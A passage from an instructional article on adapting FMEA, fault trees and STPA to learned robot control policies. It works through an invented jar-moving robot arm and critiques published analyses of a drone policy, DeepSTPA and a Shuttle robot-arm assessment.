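# Failure mode analysis for learned robot control policies

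## What failure mode analysis records, and how learned control differs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out on paper how a machine could fail. An analyst takes each item in the design, lists the ways it could stop doing its job, traces how each failure would affect the whole machine, and notes what the design already includes to prevent the failure or limit the harm. The analyst records this in a worksheet with one row per failure mode, which the people responsible for the machine use to decide what to redesign and which risks to accept.

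Engineers developed failure mode analysis for hardware. A growing number of robots now use a policy to control their movements. A policy is a trained function that turns the robot's observations into its next actions. It has no bearings or contacts, and engineers can't list the ways it might fail by studying a drawing. Only part of the worksheet applies unchanged to such a robot.

The method began in the US armed forces, which, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, developed it in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 in a procedure called MIL-P-1629. Some histories instead start with reliability engineers in the late 1950s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation. Some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota used it before then. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure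 Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a Pentagon-sponsored data centre, credits NASA, but NASA did not exist until 1958, so it could not have created a method documented in 1949.

Much of later practice is based on a revision of the military procedure, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers call MIL-STD-1629A. The department cancelled it in 1998 without replacing it, but military and space projects still use it.

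### What goes into the worksheet

Each row starts with an item and its function. The standard then distinguishes between failure mode, cause and effect. The failure mode is how an observer would see the item fail. The cause is whatever produces the mode, such as a physical or chemical process, a design defect, a manufacturing flaw, or the use of a part in the wrong application. The effect is what the mode does to the operation of the item and of every level of the system above it. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor with a crack in its silicon. The crack is the cause, and the mode is the resulting open circuit between two of the terminals, which a technician can measure from outside.

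To find an item's failure modes, the analyst checks each of its outputs against a short list. The output may start too early, fail to start when due, be intermittent, fail to stop when due, be lost during operation, or be degraded.

The analyst traces the effects of each failure from the single part up to the complete system. In the guide's example of an aircraft radio, the antenna picks up nothing (local effect), the receiver gets no signal (next higher level) and the pilot loses contact with the control tower (end effect). The analyst then rates the failure's severity by the worst outcome it could cause. The standard has four categories: catastrophic, for death or the loss of the weapon system; critical, for severe injury or major damage; marginal, for minor injury or damage; and minor, for a failure that only requires unscheduled repair.

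A detection column states how an operator or maintenance crew would discover the failure. A column for controls, or "compensating provisions" in the standard, lists backups, relief devices, alarms and any action an operator could take in time. Frequency strictly belongs on a second worksheet, which turns an FMEA into a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Criticality combines severity and frequency. Many later worksheets put everything in one row and, as IEEE describes, multiply ratings for severity, occurrence and detection into a single risk priority number. The Department of Defense requires written reasons for accepting a design with catastrophic or critical modes that the designers cannot remove, and NASA keeps such modes on a critical items list.

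### One robot and one relay

This example uses an imaginary robot arm and invented figures. The arm is bolted to the floor of a packing room, where it lifts glass jars out of a crate and puts them on a shelf. A worker stands beside the shelf, within the arm's reach. A scene camera looks down on the whole area, a wrist camera points along the gripper, and sensors in the joints measure their angles and speeds. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy built on a large pretrained model. It takes the camera images, the joint readings and a written instruction such as "move the jars to the shelf", and outputs the next movements of the arm and gripper. An ordinary programmed controller converts those movements into motor currents.

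Its stop circuit is conventional. Motor power reaches the arm through two relays in series, K1 and K2. A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current in its coil holds the contacts closed, and a spring pulls them open when the current stops. The worker can reach a stop button that cuts the current to both coils. The contacts then open, the motors lose power, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. Neither the policy nor the computer that runs it is involved in this process.

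A row for K1 might read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Relay K1 in the stop circuit |
| Function | Disconnects motor power when its coil loses current |
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed after the coil loses current |
| Cause | An overload current welds the contacts together; the return spring breaks |
| Effect | Local: K1 keeps conducting. Next level: the stop circuit depends on K2 alone. End: none while K2 works; if K2 sticks too, the arm keeps moving after the worker presses the button |
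| Severity | Critical (severe injury, in the case where both relays stick) |
| Frequency | 0.5 per million operations (invented figure) |
| Detection | An auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, shows at the next start that K1 has not opened |
| Control | K2 in series; a lockout that blocks restarting; replacement after a set number of operations |

The end effect in this row needs two failures. The standard normally requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system, but it makes exceptions. If nobody can detect a failure, the analyst has to add a second one and consider their combined effect. For a safety device or a backup, the analyst has to include the conditions that created the need for it. K1 is a safety device, so its row has to assume that something has already made the worker reach for the button. On this robot, the cause will often be a policy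 error, so even the relay's row depends on a judgement about how the policy behaves.

### What the worksheet takes for granted

K1's row is easy to fill in because a relay has a part number, a drawing and a handful of terminals, and the wiring diagram shows everything it can affect. The standard's hardware approach starts from items like this, which schematics identify one by one, and the analyst can trace their effects along known connections.

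A part of this kind also has few failure modes, and published catalogues list them. A Reliability Analysis Center guide gives three for a ceramic capacitor: it shorts in 49% of failures, drifts in value in 29% and goes open in 22%. The shares add up to 100%, which implies that the list is complete. These catalogues are less reliable than they look. The same guide gives a bipolar transistor three modes in one example (low breakdown voltage, leakage and open circuit) and two in another (short and open), with quite different shares, though both lists are short.

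The causes are physical and mostly familiar. Contacts weld, springs fatigue and insulation ages. An engineer who knows the process can choose a remedy, such as a larger contact, a lower current or an earlier replacement. Knowing the process also makes it reasonable to analyse each failure separately, since a broken spring in K1 is usually unrelated to the condition of a camera cable.

Finally, parts have a past. The Department of Defense prefers failure rates from tests on the very equipment in question under identical conditions of use, and otherwise sends the analyst to handbooks or to experience with similar items. An FMECA combines them in one product for each failure mode:

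C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the share of the part's failures that occur in this mode, and β is the probability that a failure in this mode leads to the loss named under severity. The Reliability Analysis Center applies this to a voltage regulator in a shop alarm that runs twelve hours a day for ten years, or 43,800 hours. Its transistor fails 0.502 times per million hours, 73% of those failures are shorts, and β is 1 because the circuit is so simple that each failure has one definite effect. The product is about 0.016, or about 16 shorted transistors per thousand alarms over the ten years. Without rates, the analyst uses judgement to pick a level between "frequent" and "extremely unlikely".

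### How a policy gets its behaviour

A policy is typically a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA from 2024, has 7 billion of them. A training algorithm sets the weights, and nobody programs the policy's movements.

One way is to learn from demonstrations. People drive the robot through the task, often by remote control, while a computer records what the sensors read and what the robot did. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the objective behind most VLAs, known as behaviour cloning. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action aₜ at time t, given the observations so far, o₁…oₜ, and the instruction ℓ. Training looks for the weights that minimise

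−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, ℓ)

where the sum runs over the steps of a demonstration and the algorithm averages over all demonstrations. The quantity is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. It measures resemblance to them, step by step, and has no term for broken glass or for the worker's hand.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. The designer writes a reward function, such as a point for each jar upright on the shelf and a deduction for each jar dropped. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights by trial and error to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes early rewards count for more. Much of this happens in simulation because trials on a real robot are expensive and, as Li and colleagues point out, unsafe exploration on one has physical consequences.

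Developers build a VLA from models already trained on images and text from the internet. They then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations, usually with the behaviour-cloning objective, and sometimes add a round of training with rewards or human preferences. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The owner of the jar-moving arm would add perhaps three hundred of their own (an invented figure), all showing jars being moved from crate to shelf.

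Many VLAs generate their actions partly at random. Some sample each action piece by piece from a probability distribution, as a chatbot samples words. Others start from random noise and refine it into a movement in several steps. The output is often a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the arm carries out before the policy receives new images.

None of these procedures involves a document stating what the arm should do when a jar is cracked or the worker leans across the crate. A one-sentence document of this kind does exist for K1.

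### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure comes from physical deterioration. No one can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of such parts fails at a fairly steady rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. Every copy that shares the mistake will fail whenever the triggering conditions recur, until someone changes the design.

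A policy's own errors are systematic, because weights do not wear out. Given the same weights, images, joint readings, instruction and random seed, the policy produces the same wrong movement on the first day and five years later, provided the arithmetic also runs identically. Graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the result slightly. A memory fault may corrupt a stored weight, but that is a random failure of the computer and belongs in the computer's row. Reinstalling an intact policy does not correct its errors, whereas replacing a welded relay with a new one of the same type fixes the fault, at least for a while.

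This can still look like chance to someone watching the arm. The arm places forty jars correctly and knocks over the next after changes the observer may not notice: the sun has moved, the jar stands two centimetres further left, and the seed is different. How often the error appears depends on how often such inputs occur. That in turn depends on the operating conditions, which are the range of tasks, objects, places, people and weather or light for which the analysis should hold. A new supplier of jars could therefore change the frequency of the error without any change to the robot.

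The 1980 standard's scope section states, "This standard does not apply to software." Its definition of a cause includes design defects, so an analyst could still record a systematic fault as a cause. The frequency calculation is harder to apply to such a fault, because the failure rate λ describes a part that deteriorates.

### Which assumptions survive

The assumption of separable parts mostly fails inside the policy. A VLA has an image encoder, a language model and an action decoder, but they exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. No specification defines what the encoder must output when one jar half hides another, so an analyst who suspects a fault in the encoder has no tolerance to test it against. The standard's functional approach avoids this problem by treating a function as the item and listing how its outputs can fail. The whole policy can be such an item.

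At that level the old checklist still gives usable prompts, such as the gripper closing too early, not closing, or not letting go. But "degraded output" now covers every wrong path the robot could take, including one through the worker's forearm, and no catalogue divides these paths into three modes with percentages. There is also no physical process to name as the cause. The causes lie in how well the training data matches the situation, and nobody can list them all.

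Analysing one failure at a time also misses errors caused by several conditions together. Glare on the glass, a jar of unfamiliar shape and a sleeve across the crate may each be harmless alone but together send the gripper to the wrong place, even though no part has failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works back from losses to the control actions that could lead to them, so it does not need a failed part as its starting point.

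Past failure rates are also of little help for learned policies. Fine-tuning produces a new policy, and its predecessor's record is limited evidence of how often the new one will fail. A newly made relay, by contrast, closely resembles the last ten thousand from the same production line, so their failure rate is a better guide.

All five assumptions remain usable for the relays, brakes, motors, cables, cameras and power supplies, and for the computer's electronics, but the effects of a sensor failure are harder to determine when the sensor feeds the policy. If grease smears the lens of the wrist camera, for example, the failure mode is familiar, the cause is plain, and the maintenance log may even provide a rate. But the effect at the next level depends on what the policy does with a blurred image, which no drawing shows. The arm might stop short, or it might set a jar down five centimetres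 beyond the edge of the shelf. Engineers therefore need to run experiments with the policy to fill in the effect column for such a sensor. They don't need experiments to determine the stop circuit's own effects, because motor power runs through K1 and K2 whatever the policy outputs, and they can read the consequence of a welded contact off the wiring diagram.

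## Choosing a method and writing down the failure modes

Before filling in any rows for the jar-moving arm's policy, the analyst has to decide where to start. FMEA starts from an item and works up to the harm it could do. Fault tree analysis starts from one harmful event and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. STPA also starts from harm, but it identifies commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if every part works. The methods need different information, and some of it does not exist for a learned policy.

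### What each method needs and finds

FMEA needs a list of items and their failure modes. Its strength is that every relay, cable and brake gets a row, including parts nobody had suspected. It handles combinations of failures poorly, and the policy has no existing catalogue of failure modes.

A fault tree needs one precisely worded event and enough knowledge of the design to say what could bring it about. The analyst puts the event at the top and joins the contributing events beneath it with logic gates. Under an AND gate all the events have to happen, and under an OR gate one is enough. For the example robot, the top event might be "the gripper hits the worker's hand". This requires the policy to steer the gripper into the hand AND the arm not to stop in time. The arm does not stop in time if the worker presses the button too late OR if relays K1 and K2 both stick. When the events are independent,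 the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and, if they rarely coincide, adds them at an OR gate:

P(hit) ≈ P(policy error) × [P(late press) + P(K1 sticks) × P(K2 sticks)]

If both relays have the invented rate from K1's row, the product of their rates is 0.25 in a trillion. If the worker presses too late half the time (also an invented figure), the relays make no practical difference to the result. An analyst who sees this will work on the policy and the worker's reaction time before buying better relays.

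The fault tree stops at "policy error" because nobody knows which internal events to put beneath it. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object even to giving such an event a probability, because the calculation assumes that failures occur at random and, in their view, software failures do not. Their objection goes a little too far for a learned policy, whose errors have a frequency as long as the operating conditions stay the same.

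STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it, and an accident can happen if the commands do not keep the process within safe limits. The analyst has to know who or what controls what, but does not need failure rates and can start before there is a detailed design. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) says the method can help anticipate problems caused by software, human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

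Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but it was missing from the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so an analyst going through the parts one by one could easily have missed the problem.

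Leveson and Thomas also say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and they cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as evidence. The claim may well be right for systems that depend heavily on software, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

All three methods make sense for the example robot. Ordinary FMEA rows suit the relays, brakes and cables. STPA's questions suit the policy, and the analyst can record the answers as FMEA rows so that one worksheet covers the whole robot. Fault trees are useful for the two or three worst events, which happen only if several safeguards fail together.

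### Unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "the moving gripper is within 10 cm of a person" (an invented limit). A broken part or poor light is not a hazard in this sense.
2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of commands and feedback. The worker gives the policy an instruction, the policy sends movements to the motor controller, and the cameras and joint sensors report back. The worker also has a separate line to the stop circuit.
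3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst goes through each command and asks when it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why the controller might give an unsafe command, and why the robot might carry out a correct command badly or not at all.

Some authors count the writing of safety requirements as a fifth step. In the third step, a command can be unsafe in four ways:

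- The controller does not give it when the situation calls for it.
- The controller gives it when it leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A command with the wrong strength or direction belongs in the category "giving a command that leads to a hazard." Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the categories cover only the kinds of command error, not the situations in which the errors occur. An analyst can fill in all four for a camera-driven robot and still overlook the case where a worker bends down to tie a shoelace.

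Each unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the situation, and the hazard it leads to. One for the example robot might be "The policy gives a lowering movement while a hand is between the jar and the shelf [gripper too close to a person]." The analyst must keep this entry even though the robot has a stop button, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the button does not work.

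The analyst can then restate the entry as a requirement that the policy must not lower a jar while a hand is between the jar and the shelf. For many learned policies, this will be the first written statement of what the robot must not do.

People also count as controllers in STPA. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot for breast screening, lists common reasons for an operator's unsafe action. The system's feedback may be missing, late or unclear, the operator may misunderstand how the system behaves, or the written procedure may contain a mistake. All of these could apply to the worker beside the shelf, who has to guess from the arm's movement whether it is about to stop.

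### A drone policy split into phases

In STPA, the analyst is supposed to identify separate commands, which is difficult when one network does everything. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing the mission instead of the controller. They train the policy on the whole mission, then test it one phase at a time, scoring each phase separately.

The example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 m of the target. The analysis lists four losses (injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure) and three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, does not reach its destination, or does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The policy was trained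 by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps.

They then studied successful flights and divided them into three phases: takeoff and flight from point to point, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Because the phases come from successful flights, recovery from an excessive manoeuvre has no phase of its own, although failure to recover is one of the three hazards.

The published results cover obstacle avoidance only. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point on the far side. Senczyszyn and colleagues identify four unsafe actions:

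- The policy does not steer away when it approaches an obstacle.
- It takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle.
- It steers away too late.
- It steers away too weakly to keep a safe distance.

The table lists weak steering in the column for actions that stop too soon or last too long. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, weak steering belongs with commands of the wrong strength, so that column should be empty. The table therefore has no entry for a drone that turns away correctly but straightens out before it has passed the tree.

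The team next raised the wind speed and measured how often the drone got past a single tree.

| Wind speed | Success rate | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 20 |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | not stated |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | not stated |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 20 |
| 18 m/s | 40% | not stated |

The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The team attributes the two failures to steering that was too weak. At 9 m/s, the policy steered too weakly on some flights and too strongly on others.

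The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind speeds of up to 4.5 m/s. One flight in twenty failed at 4.5 m/s. If they flew 20 times in that wind, as seems likely from the round percentages, that rate is based on a single failure. The perfect scores are not strong evidence either, since a policy that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

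A more basic problem with calling the policy safe is that, even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m limit. The team acknowledges this but says it did not lead to a loss. However, they list coming too close to an obstacle as the first hazard in their own analysis, and STPA is meant to prevent hazards whether or not a crash follows. They also ran all the tests in simulation and give no results for landing in wind. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in simulation with one tree, they saw no failed flights at 2.25 m/s or below.

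The team's earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), state that the drone kept the minimum separation in calm air. The later paper is more likely to be right, because it describes the individual flight paths and adds a penalty to the reward function to correct the problem. The slides also report that training with wind raised success from 55% to 95%, but they don't give the number of flights. The paper describes the extra training, 3 million time steps at each wind level, but leaves the results to future work.

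Splitting the mission into phases is still useful because it requires no knowledge of the network's internals and gave the team a specific behaviour to measure under a specific disturbance. A test of whole missions in calm air would have missed the fall from 100% to 40%.

### Extending STPA to the training process

The drone analysis covers the robot in operation, but a policy's faults often originate in its development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how other researchers had dealt with this, narrowing 144 publications to the 31 that combined STPA with machine learning. Most concerned vehicles, and only a few concerned robots that work beside people. Only two of the 31 modelled development as well as operation, and none divided a learned component into smaller parts.

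Their own version, DeepSTPA, does both. It treats the developer as another controller, whose actions include preparing the data or simulator, designing the reward function, choosing training settings and evaluating the result. It also divides the network into layers. They tried it on a car's automatic emergency brake, controlled by a network that estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate.

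The entries for the developer are the more useful half. "Incomplete reward function design" describes something a person did that a colleague can check, for instance by looking for a collision penalty. Analyzing only the moving car would not have produced this entry.

The entries for the layers are harder to use. In one, a filter in the network covers too large an area of its input, or moves across it in steps that are too long, and so picks up too little information. This entry is in the column for unsafe actions, but it is a cause. It may explain why the car brakes wrongly, but it doesn't describe what the car does or in what situation. For a VLA with billions of weights, an analyst could write thousands of such entries without learning when the arm might hit someone.

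Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as "partial", but they also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and difficult. They made these ratings themselves and did not have a separate team analyse the same brake with each method. They mainly argue that a larger diagram contains more control actions and so yields more unsafe ones, which is true but doesn't show that the extra entries matter. For the example robot, the developer's decisions are worth recording as causes, in the column next to the failure mode.

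### Writing rows for the policy

In a functional FMEA that treats the whole policy as one item, the analyst first has to write down the policy's function, because the policy can only fail at something it is supposed to do. "Move the jars to the shelf" is too short. For the carrying phase alone, the function might be "Hold the jar upright and bring it over the shelf, at no more than 0.25 m/s when a person is within 50 cm." These limits and all those below are invented.

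The next step is to divide the task into phases, because a single success rate doesn't show where a policy fails. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies on real arms that had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded 13 times out of 20 and the other 14 times. Six of the first policy's seven failures came at the start, when it missed the bar or dropped it early. The second policy picked up the bar every time, but in all six of its failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. With glass jars, most of the breakages would happen near the crate under the first pattern and near the worker under the second.

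The phases should also cover the time before the arm touches anything and after it has let go. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups 97 test scenarios for robot policies by whether the hazard comes before, during or after the task. Hazards in the first group are present when the robot starts, and it has to deal with them before it handles the object. Six phases are enough for the example robot: check, reach, grasp, carry, place and withdraw.

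The analyst has to define the boundaries of these phases by what a camera can see, because nothing inside the policy corresponds to them. For example, carrying might begin when the jar leaves the crate and end when its whole base is over the shelf. Without a rule like this, two people could put the same dropped jar in different rows.

For each phase, the analyst asks five questions, which follow STPA's four kinds of unsafe action but give wrong size a line of its own:

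- Could the arm leave out an action that the situation requires?
- Could it do the wrong thing, or act on the wrong object?
- Could it act too early, too late or out of order?
- Could it move too far, too fast or too hard, or not enough?
- Could it stop an action too soon or keep it up too long?

Asking each of the five questions about each of the six phases gives 30 prompts, some of which will produce no rows and others several. The table shows six rows for the example robot.

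| Phase | Question | Failure mode | Situation that makes it dangerous | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Wrong action | Arm reaches for a jar with a visible crack | A cracked jar is in the crate | Jar breaks in the gripper and glass falls near the worker |
| Reach | Action missing | Arm does not stop within 0.5 s of a hand entering the crate | Worker reaches in to straighten a jar | Gripper crushes the hand against a jar |
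| Carry | Wrong size | Gripper moves faster than 0.25 m/s | Worker is within 50 cm of the jar | Jar hits the worker's face or arm |
| Carry | Stopped too soon | Gripper opens before the jar's whole base is over the shelf | Worker's foot is below the jar | Jar falls on the foot |
| Place | Mistimed | Gripper opens while the jar is more than 1 cm above the shelf | Jar is near the edge of the shelf | Jar tips over the edge and breaks beside the worker |
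| Withdraw | Held too long | Arm starts back while the fingers still grip the jar | Worker is reaching towards the shelf | Arm pulls the jar off the shelf onto the worker's arm |

The columns for cause, frequency, detection and controls stay empty for now. The effects are provisional because the analyst has not yet worked out how hard the arm can hit or where the glass would go.

The fourth column is for the situation that makes the movement dangerous, which analysts easily confuse with a cause. To tell them apart, the analyst can imagine removing the condition and ask whether the robot would still make the movement. If the worker's foot were not under the jar, the gripper would still open too soon, but the jar would fall on the floor, so the foot is part of the situation. If glare makes the policy misjudge the edge of the shelf, removing the glare would stop the gripper from opening too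 soon, so the glare is a cause.

The two rows about an opening gripper describe similar behaviour. If the policy sent separate "open" and "close" commands, both rows would count as an "open" command given too early, because Leveson and Thomas use the duration category only for continuous commands. This arm's policy is assumed to output a gripper position at every step, so holding the jar is a continuous command that the policy can end too soon. Either classification works as long as the analyst does not enter the same event twice.

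Several of these failures can happen in a run that completes its task. For example, an arm can swing a jar past the worker's face at twice the permitted speed and still set it on the shelf. In the energy-bar test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues did not count collisions with other objects as failures. In their pancake flipping and serving test, they had the evaluator record collisions separately, and one policy collided with something in two of 17 runs. If the rows come only from the developer's list of failed runs, they can therefore miss these failures.

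### Entries that do not work

A common mistake is to write a cause in the column for failure modes. "Policy does not recognise a gloved hand" is a cause. Someone watching the arm can see that it did not stop when the hand entered the crate, but not what the policy recognised. A blurred image, a delayed camera or a sleeve of unusual colour could produce the same movement. If the analyst writes a mode for each suspected cause, the causes nobody thought of have no row. Leveson and Thomas warn against the same error. They reject an entry in which an aircraft's automatic brake comes on "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", and correct it to say that the brake comes on during a normal takeoff.

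"Model error" is worse because it applies to every row above. An analyst therefore cannot give it a severity, choose a test for it or say how the worker would notice it. "Hallucination", "poor generalisation" and "out-of-distribution input" have the same problem. They may be reasonable headings in a discussion of causes, but they do not describe what the arm does.

Some entries state the harm instead of the behaviour. "Arm injures worker" is an effect that many different movements could cause. Leveson and Thomas reject "provides Brake command resulting in a collision" because it doesn't say when braking is dangerous, and without that information no one can write a requirement to prevent it.

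Other entries are observable but too broad. "Arm places jar incorrectly" could mean that the jar is upside down, 2 cm to the left or on the worker's fingers. Observers would also disagree about what counts as incorrect. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Three of them watched the run, and two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone else apply them, because a second person will notice what the description leaves unclear.

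A row is specific enough if a person who knows nothing about the policy can watch a recording of one run and tell whether the failure occurred. "Gripper opens while the jar is more than 1 cm above the shelf" passes this test if the camera is at shelf height. Even a carefully worded first draft will omit some failure modes, and automated searches in simulation can help find them.

Rows can also be too narrow. A separate row for each jar size and shelf position would fill hundreds of pages with almost identical text. Splitting a row is reasonable when the failures it covers differ in their effect, in how someone would notice them, or in what would prevent them. A small jar and a large jar that fall on the floor can share a row unless only the large one could break a worker's foot.

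### Why the number of rows says little

These choices about splitting and merging determine the worksheet's length for hardware too. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA re-examined the Shuttle's failure analyses and asked McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, for an independent assessment. *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (Robinson and Schmeckpeper, 1988) covers the electrical equipment that powered and controlled the Shuttle's robot arm. The company's analysts wrote their own worksheets without using NASA's results, then compared the two.

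| Part of the equipment | NASA rows | Independent analysts' rows | Unresolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the arm | 25 | 54 | 5 |
| Deploying the arm | 18 | 80 | 0 |
| Latching the arm | 18 | 143 | 0 |
| Jettisoning the arm | 71 | 91 | 6 |
| Total | 132 | 368 | 11 |

The analysts listed 368 failure modes, according to the report's tables and the sum of the four parts, though the summary chart in the scanned copy appears to read 388. Either figure is almost three times NASA's count for the same type of equipment. The analysts also listed 124 critical items, compared with NASA's 66.

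Most of the difference in the totals comes from how the two groups counted. The analysts wrote a separate sheet for each component, while NASA put similar components in one row and sometimes gave a whole circuit a single row. The analysts also covered both the left and right arms, which were nearly identical, but NASA covered only one. Robinson and Schmeckpeper concluded that comparing the raw totals was not meaningful.

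The analysts' cross-reference list allows a rough check on the effect of grouping. In the latching equipment, five NASA rows match 96 of the analysts' sheets. One row matches 36 sheets for resistors, fuses and driver circuits, another matches 24 sheets, all for resistors, and the other three match 12 each. Merging these sheets as NASA did would remove 91 of the 236 extra rows, or nearly two-fifths of the gap. Some of the 96 sheets may cover left and right versions of the same part, so the list does not cleanly separate the effect of grouping from the effect of counting both arms.

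After matching the two sets, the analysts disagreed with NASA on 11 failure modes. They wanted NASA to add three and to raise the criticality of the other eight. The 236 extra rows therefore contained only three failure modes that, in their view, NASA had missed, but all three belonged on the critical items list. Robinson and Schmeckpeper suggest that the remaining disagreements may also come from ground rules, since NASA had worked from an older set of instructions.

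The ground rules affected both what the analysts looked for and how they counted. The analysts assumed that the flight software correctly implemented its requirements and that the crew followed procedures as written, and they left out failures of whole wiring bundles. They gave any uncommanded movement of the arm the highest criticality. They did not count an automatic check as a backup against such movement, because it was designed only to stop the arm within two feet, which might be too late to prevent a collision.

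On the example robot, the rule about software would exclude the policy, which has no detailed requirements to implement and whose behaviour is the main source of risk. The analyst should therefore put the ground rules at the top of the worksheet: the policy is one item, the task has six phases, similar jars share a row unless the effects differ, and the worker's mistakes are included.

The operating conditions belong there too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, they ran the policy eight more times from the same four arrangements, and it failed every time.

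## Recording causes when they cannot all be listed

The cause column is still empty in the six rows for the jar-moving arm's policy. An analyst can find some causes of these failures and confirm them by experiment, but cannot show that the list is complete. The list is still useful if the analyst records how they know each cause and roughly how much is missing.

### Why the list has no end

Suppose an analyst describes the packing room by 20 conditions, such as the angle of the sun, the height of the jar and the colour of the worker's sleeves, and allows each condition five values. Even these modest numbers give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different scenes. At one run a minute, the arm would need about 180 million years to try them all.

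Testing the conditions one at a time would take 100 runs, but it would miss every failure that needs two or three conditions together. The 20 conditions form 4,750 pairs of values and 142,500 triples. Each run covers many of these because every scene has a value for all 20 conditions. This also means that a failed run doesn't show which combination caused the failure, since any of its 190 pairs or 1,140 triples could be responsible. Search algorithms can choose runs more efficiently, but they can't test every possible scene.

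If a programmed arm opens its gripper too soon, an engineer can find the instruction that opens it and read the condition attached to it. A learned policy has no such instruction, because its code performs the same multiplications and additions for every movement and its behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together. The analyst therefore has to infer causes from experiments, which only test the conditions that someone thought of varying.

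Many causes do arise in a few known ways, however, and these suggest where to look.

### Misleading cues

A policy can tie its movements to something that merely accompanied the right action in the demonstrations. Researchers call this causal confusion, or shortcut learning. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes it by splitting what the robot observes into two parts. One part, u, should determine the action, such as the shape and position of an object. The other, v, only happened to go with it, such as a background texture. A policy without the problem satisfies

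P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

This means changing v while holding u fixed does not change the probability of any action a. A shortcut can arise when u and v are correlated in the training data and v is easier to learn, even if u better predicts the right action.

On the example robot, the cue might be a strip of yellow tape on the shelf, 10 cm behind the front edge (all details of this example are invented). In all three hundred demonstrations, the demonstrators let go of the jar as soon as the leading side of its base reaches the tape. The base is 6 cm across, so all of it is then over the shelf. The policy therefore opens the gripper at the tape. Months later, a cleaner replaces the strip and puts the new one 5 cm nearer the edge. The gripper now opens 5 cm too soon, while part of the jar's base is still past the shelf's edge.

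Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) produced a similar failure on a real arm in *CUPID*. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls took place against a white background. The team tested the policy only against white, and it succeeded in 44% of runs. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, which made that book fall. The demonstrations showed successful pulls, so someone checking them one by one could easily have missed the fault, which lay in how the movements and backgrounds were distributed across the whole set.

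In a VLA, a misleading cue can also compete with the written instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that VLAs can associate a task with a camera viewpoint or background, and that how susceptible they are depends strongly on the pretrained model underneath. Suppose an arm learned to move jars with the camera in one position and to empty the shelf with the camera in another. If someone moves the camera to the second position, the arm might start emptying the shelf regardless of what the worker has typed.

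### Training runs that agree until conditions change

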